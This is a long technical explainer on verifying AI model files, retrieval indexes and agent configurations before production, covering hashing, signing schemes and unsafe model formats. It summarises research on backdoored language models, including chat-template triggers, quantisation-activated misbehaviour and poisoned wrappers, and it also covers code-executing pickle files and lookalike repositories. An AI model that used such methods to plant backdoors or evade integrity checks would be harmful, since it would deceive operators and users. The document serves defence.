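# Integrity and provenance evidence for AI models, retrieval indexes and agent configurations before production

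## What goes into production and what the evidence must show

An AI system in production consists of files from several suppliers. The model weights come from one organisation, the software that runs them comes from many others, and the company that operates the system adds its own documents and instructions. Each file, or set of files released as a unit, is an artefact. Integrity evidence shows that an artefact matches the expected one byte for byte. Provenance evidence records where the artefact came from and which inputs and steps produced it.

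Buyers of ordinary software have relied on integrity and provenance evidence for years, but the practice is new for AI components. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry body, set out how producers should sign models and how users should check the signatures. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (March 2026), joint guidance from the cyber agencies of eight countries, divides the supply chain into data, models, software, infrastructure and third-party services.

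### The support assistant and its parts

Suppose a company wants an assistant to answer customers' questions about its products. It picks a 7-billion-parameter open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, the weights take up 14 GB. To run the model on cheaper hardware, the company downloads a version that a third party has quantised by rounding each weight to about 4 bits. This shrinks the file to roughly 3.5 GB, plus some overhead for the scaling factors that turn the rounded values back into approximate weights.

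Using a stranger's quantised copy of a model is normal practice. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, note that model makers typically release full-precision weights and leave community members to produce the files people deploy. Most of those files use GGUF, a format that packs everything into one file. As of April 2026, Hugging Face, the largest public hub for models, hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories.

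A model file holds the tokenizer settings and the chat template as well as the weights. The tokenizer settings determine how text splits into the numbered units a model reads. The chat template is a small program that converts a conversation into the text layout the model learned in training. It runs at every request and can put text into the prompt ahead of the operator's instructions. Anyone who edits the template can therefore change the model's behavior without changing its weights. Fogel and colleagues did this with fewer than ten added lines. When a trigger phrase appeared in the user's message, factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average; without the phrase, they measured no loss. *BadTemplate* (2026) also describes an attack that uses the template to insert text into the system prompt, where the user never sees it.

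To run the file, the company needs loading code, a program that reads the weights into memory and executes the template. The program depends on dozens of software libraries, and the company ships both in a container image, a packaged file system with everything the program needs.

The model has no information about the company's products, so the company adds retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It splits 20,000 product documents into passages and uses a second, smaller model to compute an embedding for each passage. An embedding is a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The passages and their embeddings form the RAG index. When a customer asks a question, the system embeds it, fetches the passages with the nearest embeddings and adds them to the prompt. The embedding model is also an artefact that goes into production, and it is easy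 to overlook.

Finally, the assistant is an agent, meaning the model can act as well as answer. The model outputs a tool call, a surrounding program runs it and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the task is done. This assistant has three company tools (look up an order, open a ticket, issue a refund) and a connection to one remote tool server that another firm operates. The agent configuration holds the system prompt, the tool definitions, the permissions and the model settings.

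### Where the parts can change

Each part moves from a source, through a registry (the company's store of named and numbered versions), to the machines that serve customers. At every stage, someone can alter a part, swap it for another or label it wrongly. Many of the problems listed below can happen without an attacker.

| Part | At the source | In the registry | In production |
|---|---|---|---|
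| Weights | The quantiser starts from the wrong revision of the model | Someone uploads a new file under an old version number | A server loads last month's copy from its cache |
| Tokenizer and chat template | A redistributor edits the template and leaves the weights alone | The entry records the origin of the weights and omits the template | A start-up option overrides the bundled template |
| Loading code and libraries | An attacker publishes a package under a near-identical name, or takes over the real one | A container label moves to a different image | The machine installs a newer library when it starts |
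| RAG index | Someone edits a product document | An index from one embedding model carries the name of another | A nightly job adds passages that nobody has tested |
| Prompts and own tools | A developer changes a line without review | The entry pairs a new prompt with old tool definitions | An administrator widens a permission on the live system |
| Remote tool server | Its operator changes the code | The registry holds only an address | The server sends new tool descriptions |

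Most of these have precedents in ordinary software. The version 1.2 specification of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, an industry framework for protecting software between its source code and its users) lists nine points of attack, with a known case for each. In one case, attackers broke into the server that held the source code of the PHP language and inserted two malicious changes. At SolarWinds, attackers compromised the build platform, which turns source code into a finished program, so that every build contained malicious behaviour. At Codecov, attackers used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the storage bucket from which users downloaded directly. The Codecov case applies most directly to the support assistant, because a thief with the quantiser's password could replace the 3.5 GB file and leave everything else on the page unchanged.

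SLSA does not directly address some of the nine threats. If the producer is malicious, or the user picks a package with a deceptively similar name, an accurate build record does not stop the attack, though it may make the attack easier to discover.

### Digests, signatures and attestations

Three cryptographic tools do most of the work, and all of them start from the digest. A cryptographic hash function takes a file of any size and computes a short value of fixed length from it. The same file always gives the same digest. Here is what SHA-256, a common hash function, gives for the word "hello" with a small and with a capital first letter:

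```
hello  2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824
Hello  185f8db32271fe25f561a6fc938b2e264306ec304eda518007d1764826381969
```

The two inputs differ by a single bit, and the outputs have nothing visibly in common. The quantised model has about 28 billion bits in its weights, and flipping any one of them changes its 64-character digest just as completely. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same SHA-256 digest, so a match is very strong evidence that two files are identical.

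A mismatch, however, shows only that the files differ. The 14 GB original and the 3.5 GB copy have unrelated digests, so comparing them can't show whether the copy is a legitimate quantisation of the original or a malicious replacement.

A digest check is also only as trustworthy as the source of the expected value. If the download page lists both the file and its digest, anyone who can replace the file can replace the digest too. NCSC New Zealand also cautions that hashes and signatures check integrity against the source, so they miss any change made before publication.

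Signatures let users detect when an attacker has replaced both a file and the digest published beside it. The signer creates a pair of mathematically linked keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The signer then uses the private key to compute a signature from the file's digest. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the digest, but an attacker who replaces the file on the download page can't produce a valid signature for it without the private key. For a model that consists of many files, the signer signs a manifest, which lists each file and its digest.

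A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed a particular digest. It doesn't identify the holder, so the verifier also needs a trusted link between the key and a person or organisation. Anyone who steals the key can also produce valid signatures.

An attestation is a signed, machine-readable statement about an artefact, which it identifies by digest. CoSAI sorts these statements into integrity claims (the model has this digest), provenance claims (this process with these inputs produced it) and claims about any other property, such as a benchmark score. For the support assistant, the third party could sign a statement that it made the 3.5 GB file from the 14 GB one, naming both digests and the quantisation program, its version and its settings. The company would first decide whether it trusts the signer, then check the signature, and only then rely on the content. The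 cryptography guarantees that the signer made the claim and that nobody has edited it since, but not that the claim is true. CoSAI addresses false claims through accountability, because a signer found to have lied loses credibility for future claims.

### Five separate questions

With these tools an organisation can ask for evidence, but it has to know what it is asking. Five questions often get run together:

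1. Are these the expected bytes? (digest)
2. Who vouches for them? (signature)
3. What process produced them? (provenance attestation)
4. What do they contain? (file inspection and bills of materials, which are lists of components)
5. Do they behave well? (testing)

Integrity and provenance evidence covers the first four questions. Behaviour has to be tested, since answers to the other questions don't establish it. Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, proposes giving each source of evidence a fixed list of properties it may establish and having the system reject any claim outside that list. Under this rule, a bill of materials can list a system's parts but cannot show that the system meets its requirements. Koch's design is described in a preprint and has a reference implementation but no field trial. Real cases nevertheless show why the separation matters.

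**A matching digest does not show who published a file.** In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. Soon afterwards, a repository named Open-OSS/privacy-filter appeared on Hugging Face with OpenAI's description copied word for word. According to The Hacker News (2026), it reached the hub's trending list and delivered a program that steals information from Windows machines. A user who compared the download with a digest from that repository could have found a match, because the files were exactly what the repository's owner had published, even though that owner wasn't OpenAI.

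**Checking the publisher does not verify the sources.** SLSA lists The Great Suspender, a popular browser extension with public source code, as a case in which an attacker published software that did not come from the purported sources. A check that the update came from the extension's usual publisher would have passed. A provenance record would have shown the difference by naming the sources actually used.

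An artifact can have accurate provenance and still contain malicious code. On May 11, 2026, attackers got malicious code into the release pipeline of TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages, and published 84 malicious package files from it. According to SLSA (2026), the attestations on those files were cryptographically valid and named the correct builder, repository and workflow, because the project's own pipeline had produced the files. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* quotes the security firm StepSecurity as saying that provenance confirms which pipeline ran, but not whether it was behaving as intended. Detecting the malware required inspecting the contents of the packages. SLSA adds that the build platform lacked the isolation required by SLSA's highest build level, and that a platform with that isolation would have blocked this route.

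**Authentic files with harmful behaviour.** This case is the closest to the support assistant. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Egashira, Staab and colleagues fine-tuned a model to misbehave, then trained the misbehaviour away while keeping the weights within ranges that would mostly still round to the malicious values. The published model looked harmless at full precision, but the bad behaviour returned once an honest third party quantised it. The two versions differed by up to 88.7 percentage points on insecure code generation. A malware scanner would find nothing in the quantised file, because it contains ordinary numbers in an ordinary format, and the third party's provenance record would be complete and true. A company that had tested only the 14 GB original would have learned very little about the file it was going to run.

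Testing the right file can still miss a harmful change. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Getting Smarter. Is Your Supply Chain Keeping Up?* describes a 2023 case in which researchers uploaded a modified open model that passed normal tests and spread misinformation only on specific prompts. A more basic weakness is that a test result applies only to the file tested, which may not be the file in service, so the evidence must also show that the two files' bytes match.

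### Promotion

Promotion moves an artefact from development or testing into production. Usually, a deployment program does this by looking up a name in the registry and fetching whatever it finds there.

Suppose the registry has an entry called "support-model, version 2". On Monday the test team downloads the file, tests it and marks the entry as approved. On Wednesday the quantiser notices a wrong setting and uploads a corrected file, which the company's synchronisation job copies into the registry, still as version 2. On Friday the deployment program sets the servers to run version 2, but one of them restarts after a fault and loads version 1 from its cache. Nobody has attacked the system and the dashboard shows a green tick, but the registry now holds a different file from the one that was tested, and that server is running a third.

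Someone can reassign a version number to a different file, but a digest is calculated from the file's contents and changes if they do. If the test team had recorded its approval against the digest of Monday's file, both Wednesday's upload and the cached copy would have failed a comparison. Koch requires any evidence to match the exact digest of the item in question before it is admitted, because "a correct test can be bound to the wrong commit" (a commit is one saved state of the source code). NCSC New Zealand likewise advises organisations to keep a registry of the specific model versions they have verified, tested and approved.

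CoSAI recommends checking the signature right after download and again immediately before the program loads the model into memory, since the file can change while it is on disk. Koch wants the digest, the policy and the approver's authority rechecked together immediately before deployment, so that no change made after approval goes unnoticed. A promotion gate is an automatic check that blocks promotion when the required evidence is missing or invalid.

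Checking that the model file in production is the one that was tested is fairly easy, because the file doesn't change. The index grows every night, so a digest from Monday's test is out of date by Tuesday unless the company freezes a copy for each release. The remote tool server has no file the company can hash. The company can record the address and the tool descriptions it received on the day of the test, but someone else controls the code behind them.

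## How model files are signed and verified

A published model file doesn't change, so it is the easiest part of the support assistant to sign, but there was no common way to sign one until 2025. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) released a free signing tool for the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, they observed that public hubs offered no way to tell whether an uploaded model matched what its makers had intended in training, or to trace it back to them. In June 2025, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, turned the tool's signature file into a standard that other programs can implement.

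### From a folder of files to one signed bundle

The 14 GB original of the assistant's model would normally arrive as a folder holding several weight files, a settings file, the tokenizer and the chat template. An OMS tool signs it in five steps:

1. The tool computes a digest for every file, using SHA-256 or another hash function called BLAKE2. It can cut a very large file into pieces and hash each piece separately.
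2. It writes a manifest with one entry per file, giving the file's path and its digest.
3. It places the manifest in an in-toto statement. In-toto is a framework for recording the steps of a software supply chain. Its statements have a fixed layout, which existing supply-chain tools can read: the artefacts concerned, identified by digest, and the signer's claims about them.
4. It signs the statement and puts statement and signature into one envelope, in a format called DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope), so that nobody has to keep two files together.
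5. It wraps the envelope in a Sigstore bundle, which adds the material for checking the signature. Sigstore is an open-source signing system that also runs as a free public service. OMS uses its file format even when the signer doesn't use the service.

The layers nest like this (the digests are invented and shortened):

```
model.sig   (Sigstore bundle)
  verification material: public key, certificates, or certificate + log entry
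  DSSE envelope
    signature
    in-toto statement
      weights-1-of-2.safetensors   sha256  71c0...
      weights-2-of-2.safetensors   sha256  e4b9...
      config.json                  sha256  0a3d...
      tokenizer.json               sha256  5f82...
      chat_template.jinja          sha256  c617...
```

The bundle is a small file that sits beside the model, so it works the same way for every model format. CoSAI considered storing the signature inside the model file, but each format would then have needed its own extension, and new formats keep appearing.

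The main reason not to sign each file separately, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), is that someone could combine validly signed files from different releases, and every signature would still pass. For example, they could pair last month's chat template with this month's weights, producing a model that nobody released. Signing everything as one blob would catch the mixture, but users would have to download and hash the whole package even if they needed only part of it. A signed manifest avoids both problems. The tool can hash the files in parallel, and a user who needs only one of several weight formats in a repository can check only that one. CoSAI also suggests computing a single root digest over the manifest, so that other documents can refer to the whole model by one value.

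The signer decides what goes into the folder. In Red Hat's worked example, the user deletes the hidden version history directory before signing, so the signature doesn't cover it. That omission is harmless, but a careless signer could leave out the chat template in the same way.

### What the verifier checks, and in what order

A person first has to decide whose signature to accept. A program then does the rest of the verification, which is arithmetic, without help.

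1. The company writes down the identity it expects and the issuer that must have vouched for that identity.
2. The verifying program compares the key or certificate in the bundle with that expectation.
3. It checks that the signature matches the statement in the envelope.
4. It extracts the manifest, recomputes the digest of each file on disk and compares the two lists.
5. It applies any remaining rules. CoSAI's example is a ban on pickle, a file format that can run code when a program loads it.

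In keyless signing, described below, an identity is typically an email address or the name of an automated workflow, and the issuer is the login service that checked it. The OMS command-line tool takes both as input. The issuer matters because two login services could confirm the same email address, one after a careful check and the other after none.

Accepting any valid signature would give almost no protection, since anyone with an email account can produce one. Copying the expected signer identity from the download page is as unsafe as copying a digest from it. The company has to get the identity from another source, such as the publisher's own documentation or a contract, and store it in its deployment policy.

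Red Hat demonstrates a failure at step 4 by signing a 2-billion-parameter IBM model, verifying it, deleting one settings file and verifying it again. The second verification fails with a signature mismatch because the folder no longer matches the manifest, even though the signature and the weights are unchanged.

A program that checks only the files named in the manifest will miss any new file an attacker adds, and some loaders will load it. CoSAI recommends that hubs consider rejecting uploads that contain files the manifest doesn't list. A company that checks only some of a model's files should load only those files and ideally delete the rest.

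### Three ways to sign

OMS lets the signer choose how to manage keys. The three methods below all produce the same kind of bundle but differ in how a verifier links a signature to a name.

With a **long-lived key**, the publisher creates a key pair once and uses it for years. The verifier needs only a trustworthy copy of the public key. This is the simplest arrangement, and it works well between two teams in the same company. It scales badly because every user has to obtain the right public key, and if someone steals the private key, the publisher has to warn them all.

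In a **certificate chain**, an authority signs a certificate that links a public key to an organisation. The verifier stores only the authority's root certificate, which can cover hundreds of signers. A self-signed certificate has no authority behind it, so it gives a verifier little more than a bare key would. Red Hat warns that many organisations' security policies discourage self-signed certificates.

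In the example commands that Maruseac and colleagues give, keyless verification takes an expected identity, but certificate verification takes only a root certificate. A company that supplies the root certificate of a large public authority should therefore assume that a certificate issued to somebody else could pass, and should check the name in the certificate separately. Using a private authority that issues certificates only to the company's own release team largely avoids this problem.

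**Keyless signing** uses a key pair for only a few minutes. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends it as the default for models. The publisher, or the publisher's training workflow, logs in to an identity provider such as GitHub, which issues a token confirming who logged in. The signing tool creates a new key pair and sends the token and public key to Sigstore's certificate authority, which returns a short-lived certificate tying the key to that identity. The tool signs the model and records the signature and certificate in a transparency log, a public, append-only record of signing events. It can then delete the private key.

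An expired certificate is normally a reason to reject a signature. But the log records when the model was signed, so a verifier can still check the signature years later by confirming that the certificate was valid at that time. The bundle contains the log entry's details, including the time and an inclusion proof, which is a short series of digests showing that the entry is in the log.

Keyless signing removes the key that a thief might steal from a laptop, but a thief can still take over the account or workflow that logs in, as the TanStack attackers did. Logging can't stop an insider with access to the right account from releasing a model as if the company had signed it. It does create a public entry that the company can notice if somebody is watching for entries under its name. Sigstore therefore somewhat overstates the protection when it writes that logging helps monitor signing events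 so that a rogue insider can't release models this way.

A public log also reveals that a signing took place and who the signer was, which a company may not want for an internal model. OMS supports private Sigstore instances for such cases.

| | Long-lived key | Certificate chain | Keyless |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier holds in advance | The signer's public key | A root certificate and the expected name | The expected identity and issuer, plus the public keys of Sigstore's authority and log |
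| The verifier trusts | The signer to keep the key secret | The signer, and the authority that issued the certificate | The identity provider, the authority, the log, and the signer's hold on the account |
| Verifying in an air-gapped site | Works | Works, but news of revoked certificates has to come in by hand | Works if the bundle contains the log proof and someone brings in Sigstore's keys |
| Signing in an air-gapped site | Works | Works with a certificate issued beforehand | Needs a private Sigstore instance inside the site |

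An air-gapped site has no connection to outside networks, so someone has to carry in everything the verifier needs. The two older methods were designed for this. Keyless verification can work there too, because the bundle already contains the certificate and the log proof, but nobody inside the site can check the public log for suspicious new entries. A company that runs models at such a site will often find it practical to verify the publisher's keyless signature at the site's boundary, then sign the accepted files again with a key from its own authority.

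### The signed original and the quantised copy

A signature verifies only the file it was made for. Even if the model's maker signs the 14 GB release correctly, that signature can't verify the 3.5 GB copy that the company runs for its support assistant.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, describe this as normal for people who run models on their own machines. An obvious and worthwhile remedy is for the quantiser to sign the small file. If the signing identity were separate from the quantiser's hub account, the company could detect if someone who had stolen only the hub password later replaced the file. The signature would also identify someone the company could hold responsible.

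A signature on the 3.5 GB file would not show that it came from the 14 GB one. As Liu and Tsai point out, a dishonest quantiser can validly sign a backdoored file, and since the quantiser usually isn't the maker, no signature connects the two releases. CoSAI's scheme for such cases is signature chaining, in which each party that transforms a model signs its output and links it to the signed input. The chain records what each party claims to have done. Confirming the quantiser's claim is a question of provenance and requires someone to repeat the quantisation and compare digests.

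### A valid signature from the wrong publisher

In the 2023 demonstration known as PoisonGPT, researchers uploaded an altered open model under the name EleuterAI, omitting the "h" from the real publisher's name, EleutherAI. Open-OSS/privacy-filter, the fake OpenAI repository from April 2026, used a cruder version of the same trick.

If both repositories had been signed, the altered model would still have passed every cryptographic check, because EleuterAI could have logged in with its own account, obtained a genuine certificate for its own name and signed the model.

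OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), an account of a signing experiment at Google's model hub Kaggle, claims that signing ends the guessing about whether a model came from Meta or from a spoofed account. This is true for a program configured with the exact expected identity, because a string comparison detects even one missing letter. But a person who sees a "signed" label on a page is in much the same position as before, because the lookalike's page would also have the label, which might make it more convincing.

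This leaves the first contact with a publisher as the weak point. Someone has to establish once, independently of the suspect page, which identity the real publisher signs with. If they get it wrong, the system will check every later release against the wrong identity.

### When the hub itself is breached

After the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026, anyone who had recently downloaded a model from the site had reason to ask whether its files were the ones the publisher had uploaded. Users could check a file themselves if they had the publisher's signature or had recorded the file's digest before the intrusion. Otherwise, they had to rely on Hugging Face's own investigation.

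CoSAI claims that signing "completely" eliminates the risk of a malicious or compromised distributor altering a model. In their paper on *Sentry*, a research system for checking models on graphics processors, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) also include a compromised hub among the attacks that signatures should withstand. The reasoning is sound within limits, because the hub stores the file and the signature but can't produce a new signature in the publisher's name.

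A signature protects users from files altered on a breached hub only under conditions that real deployments don't always meet. The publisher must have signed the files before uploading them, with a key or account the hub doesn't control. The user must have obtained the publisher's expected identity from somewhere other than the hub, and must run the check on their own machine. The user's company must also reject unsigned files, because otherwise an attacker can delete the signature. Even then, a breached hub could serve an older release with a valid signature.

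In *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, NVIDIA tells customers to verify models from NGC, its catalogue of models and software, using a signature and public certificate also downloaded from NGC. An attacker who controlled all three downloads could alter the model, sign it with a new key and supply a matching certificate. The signature still protects against someone who can change only the stored model files. A customer would need a copy of the certificate saved earlier or confirmed through another channel to protect against an attacker who controls all three downloads.

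The Kaggle experiment depends on the host in a different way. Authors upload as usual, and the hub signs each model automatically. To do this, the hub acts as the identity provider, confirms who the uploader is, obtains the short-lived certificate and produces the signature. This is convenient, and probably the only design that would get most authors to sign their models. But an attacker who controlled the login system could have models signed in the name of any author on the hub. The transparency log would record those signatures, and an author who monitored it could report them, though perhaps after users had already downloaded the files.

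A hub that signs on an author's behalf protects files after upload, for instance on a mirror or a user's disk. To protect against the hub itself, the author has to sign elsewhere. Maruseac and colleagues recommend signing during training and verifying at upload, at selection for deployment and whenever someone uses the model as the input to another. CoSAI adds that a signature made at the end of training provides different evidence from one made at publication, because an insider could change the model in between, and it considers both worth having.

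### A release signed only in part

A model's behaviour also depends on the text files around the weights. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) altered wrappers, which are scripts that build the prompt and process the output, and the configuration files that the wrappers read. They did not change the model. One of the defences they tested was partial signing, where the signatures covered weights, containers or packages but not the wrappers or configuration files.

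Partial signing did little to prevent the altered behaviour, which appeared in 91% to 100% of cases across the five main models before any defence and in 75% to 82% with partial signing. Even that fall is hard to credit to the signatures, since they didn't cover the altered files. Arif and colleagues attribute failures of the manipulation to how programs rendered, parsed or filtered the outputs. The payloads were deliberately harmless, mostly visible banners and disclaimers, so the study shows that this route exists but provides less evidence of how much damage an attacker could do with it.

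Arif and colleagues argue that signing the whole bundle would block the attack "by construction", because any edit to a signed wrapper changes its digest. This is a logical argument and needs no experiment, but it depends on whose signature the verifier expects. Their attacker re-uploads a modified package that users mistake for the official one, and could sign that whole bundle too. Verification would reject the package only if the verifier required the original publisher's identity.

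The GGUF format gives the support assistant some protection because a signature on the single file covers the tokenizer and chat template along with the weights. That signature does not cover what the company adds, such as a start-up option that replaces the bundled template, a settings file for the loading program, or the script that inserts retrieved passages into the prompt. If no manifest covers these additions, an attacker can use them to change the assistant's behavior without modifying the model file.

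### Who signs today

NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in the NGC catalogue since March 2025, and describes itself as the first major model hub to do so. Its page also shows a "Signed" badge on a listing of Meta's Llama 3.1. The check uses NVIDIA's certificate, so it confirms that NVIDIA published the files, but customers have to trust NVIDIA that the model is Meta's.

Kaggle's automatic signing was a prototype when OpenSSF described it in July 2025. Sigstore designed its library so that hubs such as Kaggle and Hugging Face, where the support assistant's model comes from, could build it in. In April 2025, Red Hat said it hoped for integration with Hugging Face. People from Google, NVIDIA, Intel, Meta, IBM and Microsoft contributed to OMS, but that doesn't mean those companies sign their own models with it. A public count of signed models across the large hubs is hard to find, which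 is inconvenient for anyone who wants to make signatures a condition of release.

A company that picks a popular community quantisation should therefore expect that it may have no signature. The company can still sign the file itself after inspecting and testing it. That signature would mean only that this is the file its team examined on a certain date, and it can't supply the missing history. But every server can then check for the signature, and a replacement of the file on the hub no longer matters. CoSAI treats this as normal and lets anyone add signed claims about a model.

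CoSAI describes three maturity levels. The first covers integrity and the signer's identity, the second links signatures along a chain of derived models, and the third adds structured claims about training, properties and compliance that a policy can evaluate automatically. NVIDIA's signatures are at the first level. In mid-2025, OMS had only a reserved space for extra information such as training data or hardware, so an OMS signature from that time establishes which files belong together and who signed them.

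### What hashing costs

Computing the signature takes almost no time because the signer signs a short statement. Computing the digests takes much longer because it requires reading every byte of the model, and the verifier has to repeat this at every check.

Gan and Ghodsi measured hashing time on GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters that occupied 8.6 GB. On a powerful workstation processor, it took up to 26 seconds depending on the hash function, or about a third of a gigabyte per second in the slowest case. At that rate, the support assistant's 3.5 GB file would take around 11 seconds and the 14 GB original around 42. A company that restarts a server once a week won't notice the delay, but one that starts hundreds of servers whenever traffic rises might. A promotion gate can avoid some of the delay by hashing a file as it downloads.

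Verification takes longer for larger models. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) estimate that a SHA-256 check of a 100 GB model takes several minutes on an ordinary processor and seconds on a graphics processor (GPU). Their estimates are fairly loose. They also estimate that checking 10,000 models of 50 GB each would take 50 to 100 hours, or roughly a minute per 100 GB.

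A GPU can't speed up an ordinary SHA-256 computation much, because each step depends on the result of the previous one. Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, uses a Merkle tree instead. It divides the model into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes each one independently, which suits a GPU because it can run thousands of operations at once. It then hashes the resulting digests in pairs, and repeats this until one digest remains. The 3.5 GB file would give about 427,000 blocks and need 19 rounds of pairing. Changing any byte changes its block's digest and every digest above it, including the final one.

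In its fastest design, Sentry ran between 11 and 269 times faster than the processor-based baseline. The top figure comes from SHA-3, which was slow on the processor. The gain was smaller for SHA-256, the function most people use, because modern processors have special instructions for it. With SHA-256, Sentry was between 1.1 and 30 times faster on the main test machine, depending on the model and the design, and up to 52 times faster for GPT2-XL on a data-centre GPU. Memory use also depends on the design. For GPT2-XL, copying all the weights into one continuous region first needed another 8.6 GB, while hashing them in place needed 54 MB.

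All of these measurements come from models of 8.6 GB or less, so speeds for models of 100 GB or more are extrapolations. The final digest of a Merkle tree differs from the ordinary SHA-256 digest of the same data, so the signer and verifier must compute the digest the same way, and a digest copied from a download page won't match.

Timing may be the stronger argument for checking on the GPU. If the main processor verifies a file and then passes it on, an attacker with access to the machine has a short time to change the weights between the check and their use. Both research teams want to close that gap by hashing the weights where the model will run. Sentry's model digest covers the weights in GPU memory, but the chat template and settings never go there. They need a separate check on the main processor, where hashing a few kilobytes of text takes no noticeable time.

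## How a model file can run code and how it is inspected

Digests and signatures are computed from a model file's bytes, regardless of what those bytes do. A file can therefore match its digest, carry a valid signature from the right publisher and still run an attacker's code as soon as a program opens it, because some model formats store instructions alongside the model's weights.

### Pickle files are small programs

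Most machine learning code is written in Python, and Python's built-in module for saving objects to disk is called pickle. PyTorch, the main framework for developing models, uses it by default. A PyTorch model file is typically a ZIP archive that contains a pickle file.

A pickle contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object. The loader runs them from top to bottom on a simple virtual machine, which keeps intermediate results on a stack. These four create an empty OrderedDict, a Python container that PyTorch uses for a model's named weights:

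```
GLOBAL       collections OrderedDict   find this class, put it on the stack
EMPTY_TUPLE                            put an empty set of arguments on top
REDUCE                                 call the class with those arguments
STOP                                   return the result
```

Most pickle instructions only handle numbers, text and lists. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the security-sensitive ones into three groups: imports fetch a Python function or class by name, invocations call it, and alterations change an existing object. The format puts no limit on which function a file may name. If a file names a function that runs operating-system commands, it can execute a command on the machine of anyone who loads it, even if they never query the model.

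Some objects can't be rebuilt from stored values alone, so pickle lets a Python class name a function for the loader to call, such as one that reads weights from another file. But the loader can't distinguish a legitimate call from a malicious one. Python's documentation warns users never to open pickles from untrusted sources, and *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li et al., 2025) traces public warnings back to 2011. Researchers have since found pickle models on Hugging Face that steal credentials or open a reverse shell, which gives a remote attacker a command line on the victim's machine.

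### How much pickle remains

Kellas and colleagues examined all 16,661 Hugging Face repositories that had at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. Of these, 44.9% contained pickle files, and 21% offered the model in no other format. Qin and colleagues later examined 10,023 repositories with more than 1,000 monthly downloads and found pickle in 9.3%.

These two figures cover different sets of repositories, so they don't show that pickle use fell by four-fifths. The 44.9% covers popular repositories of any age, including many from before safer formats existed, while the 9.3% covers only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. New models could avoid pickle almost entirely while millions of people kept downloading old ones that use it. The studies also used different methods. Kellas and colleagues identified formats by file extension, while Qin and colleagues checked the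 files for which Hugging Face had no valid scan result and ruled out 580 that didn't need pickle. To measure a trend, someone would have to repeat one of the counts with the same method.

In contrast to the repository counts, Kellas and colleagues found that downloads from repositories containing pickle were still rising and had reached 2.1 billion a month. About 1.7 billion of those went to repositories that also held a safer version, so the total overstates how often people loaded the pickle. But even among the newer repositories, Qin and colleagues found a pickle file from OpenAI in a model with 7.2 million monthly downloads.

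The support assistant's main model is a GGUF file, so its weights don't come as a pickle, but its embedding model's weights might. Of the 252 harmless pickle models that Kellas and colleagues collected for their tests, 76 belonged to sentence-transformers, a library for computing embeddings.

### Formats that hold only data

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a replacement for pickle. As Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, a file starts with the size of its header, followed by the header itself as JSON text and then the raw numbers. A header entry looks like this:

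```
"layers.0.attention.weight": {
  "dtype": "F16", "shape": [4096, 4096], "data_offsets": [0, 33554432]
}
```

The loader takes the first 33,554,432 bytes after the header and arranges them as a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of 16-bit numbers. The file has no way to specify a function for the loader to call. This restriction also means that safetensors can't store the model's architecture (the calculation that uses the weights), so another program has to supply it.

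GGUF, introduced in August 2023, stores more in the file. The loading program reads the settings and tokenizer as data and has its own code for each architecture it supports. Kellas and colleagues know of no dangerous operations in either format. But the chat template inside a GGUF file is still a small program, and Fogel and colleagues used one in their attack. What a template can do to the machine depends on the engine that runs it. An engine that gave templates access to ordinary Python functions would bring back much of the code-execution risk that GGUF removes.

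Storing a model as text or structured data doesn't by itself make it safe to load. In Keras, another framework, a model file describes the architecture in JSON, but some layers can contain compiled Python code, which a setting called safe mode is supposed to block. TensorFlow's SavedModel format stores a graph of operations, some of which can read files or use the network. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) examined loaders that restore complete models and are advertised as secure. They found six previously unknown flaws that let a crafted file run arbitrary code, including some in Keras's safe mode, and concluded that the file format alone can't guarantee safe loading.

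The risk of loading a model file varies considerably between formats. A loader that rebuilds whole objects has to decide which objects are acceptable, and it can get each decision wrong. A safetensors loader makes far fewer decisions, but it still has to parse a file that a stranger wrote, and a bug in how it handles sizes and positions could let a malformed header corrupt memory. Updating the loader is therefore part of the defence even when every model is in a data-only format.

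### Code that comes with the model

Safetensors files leave out the model's architecture, so a model with an unusual design needs extra code, which many publishers provide as Python files in the same repository. Hugging Face's transformers library downloads and runs these files if the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option. The code then has the same access to the machine as any other program the user runs, even if the weights are in a safe format.

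In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026), Siddiq, Romel and colleagues counted 36,697 Hugging Face repositories with such code, or 1.74% of about 2.1 million. Some of these repositories contain well-known models. The paper's worked example, DeepSeek-R1, came with a Python configuration file that the library runs when a user loads the model with this option.

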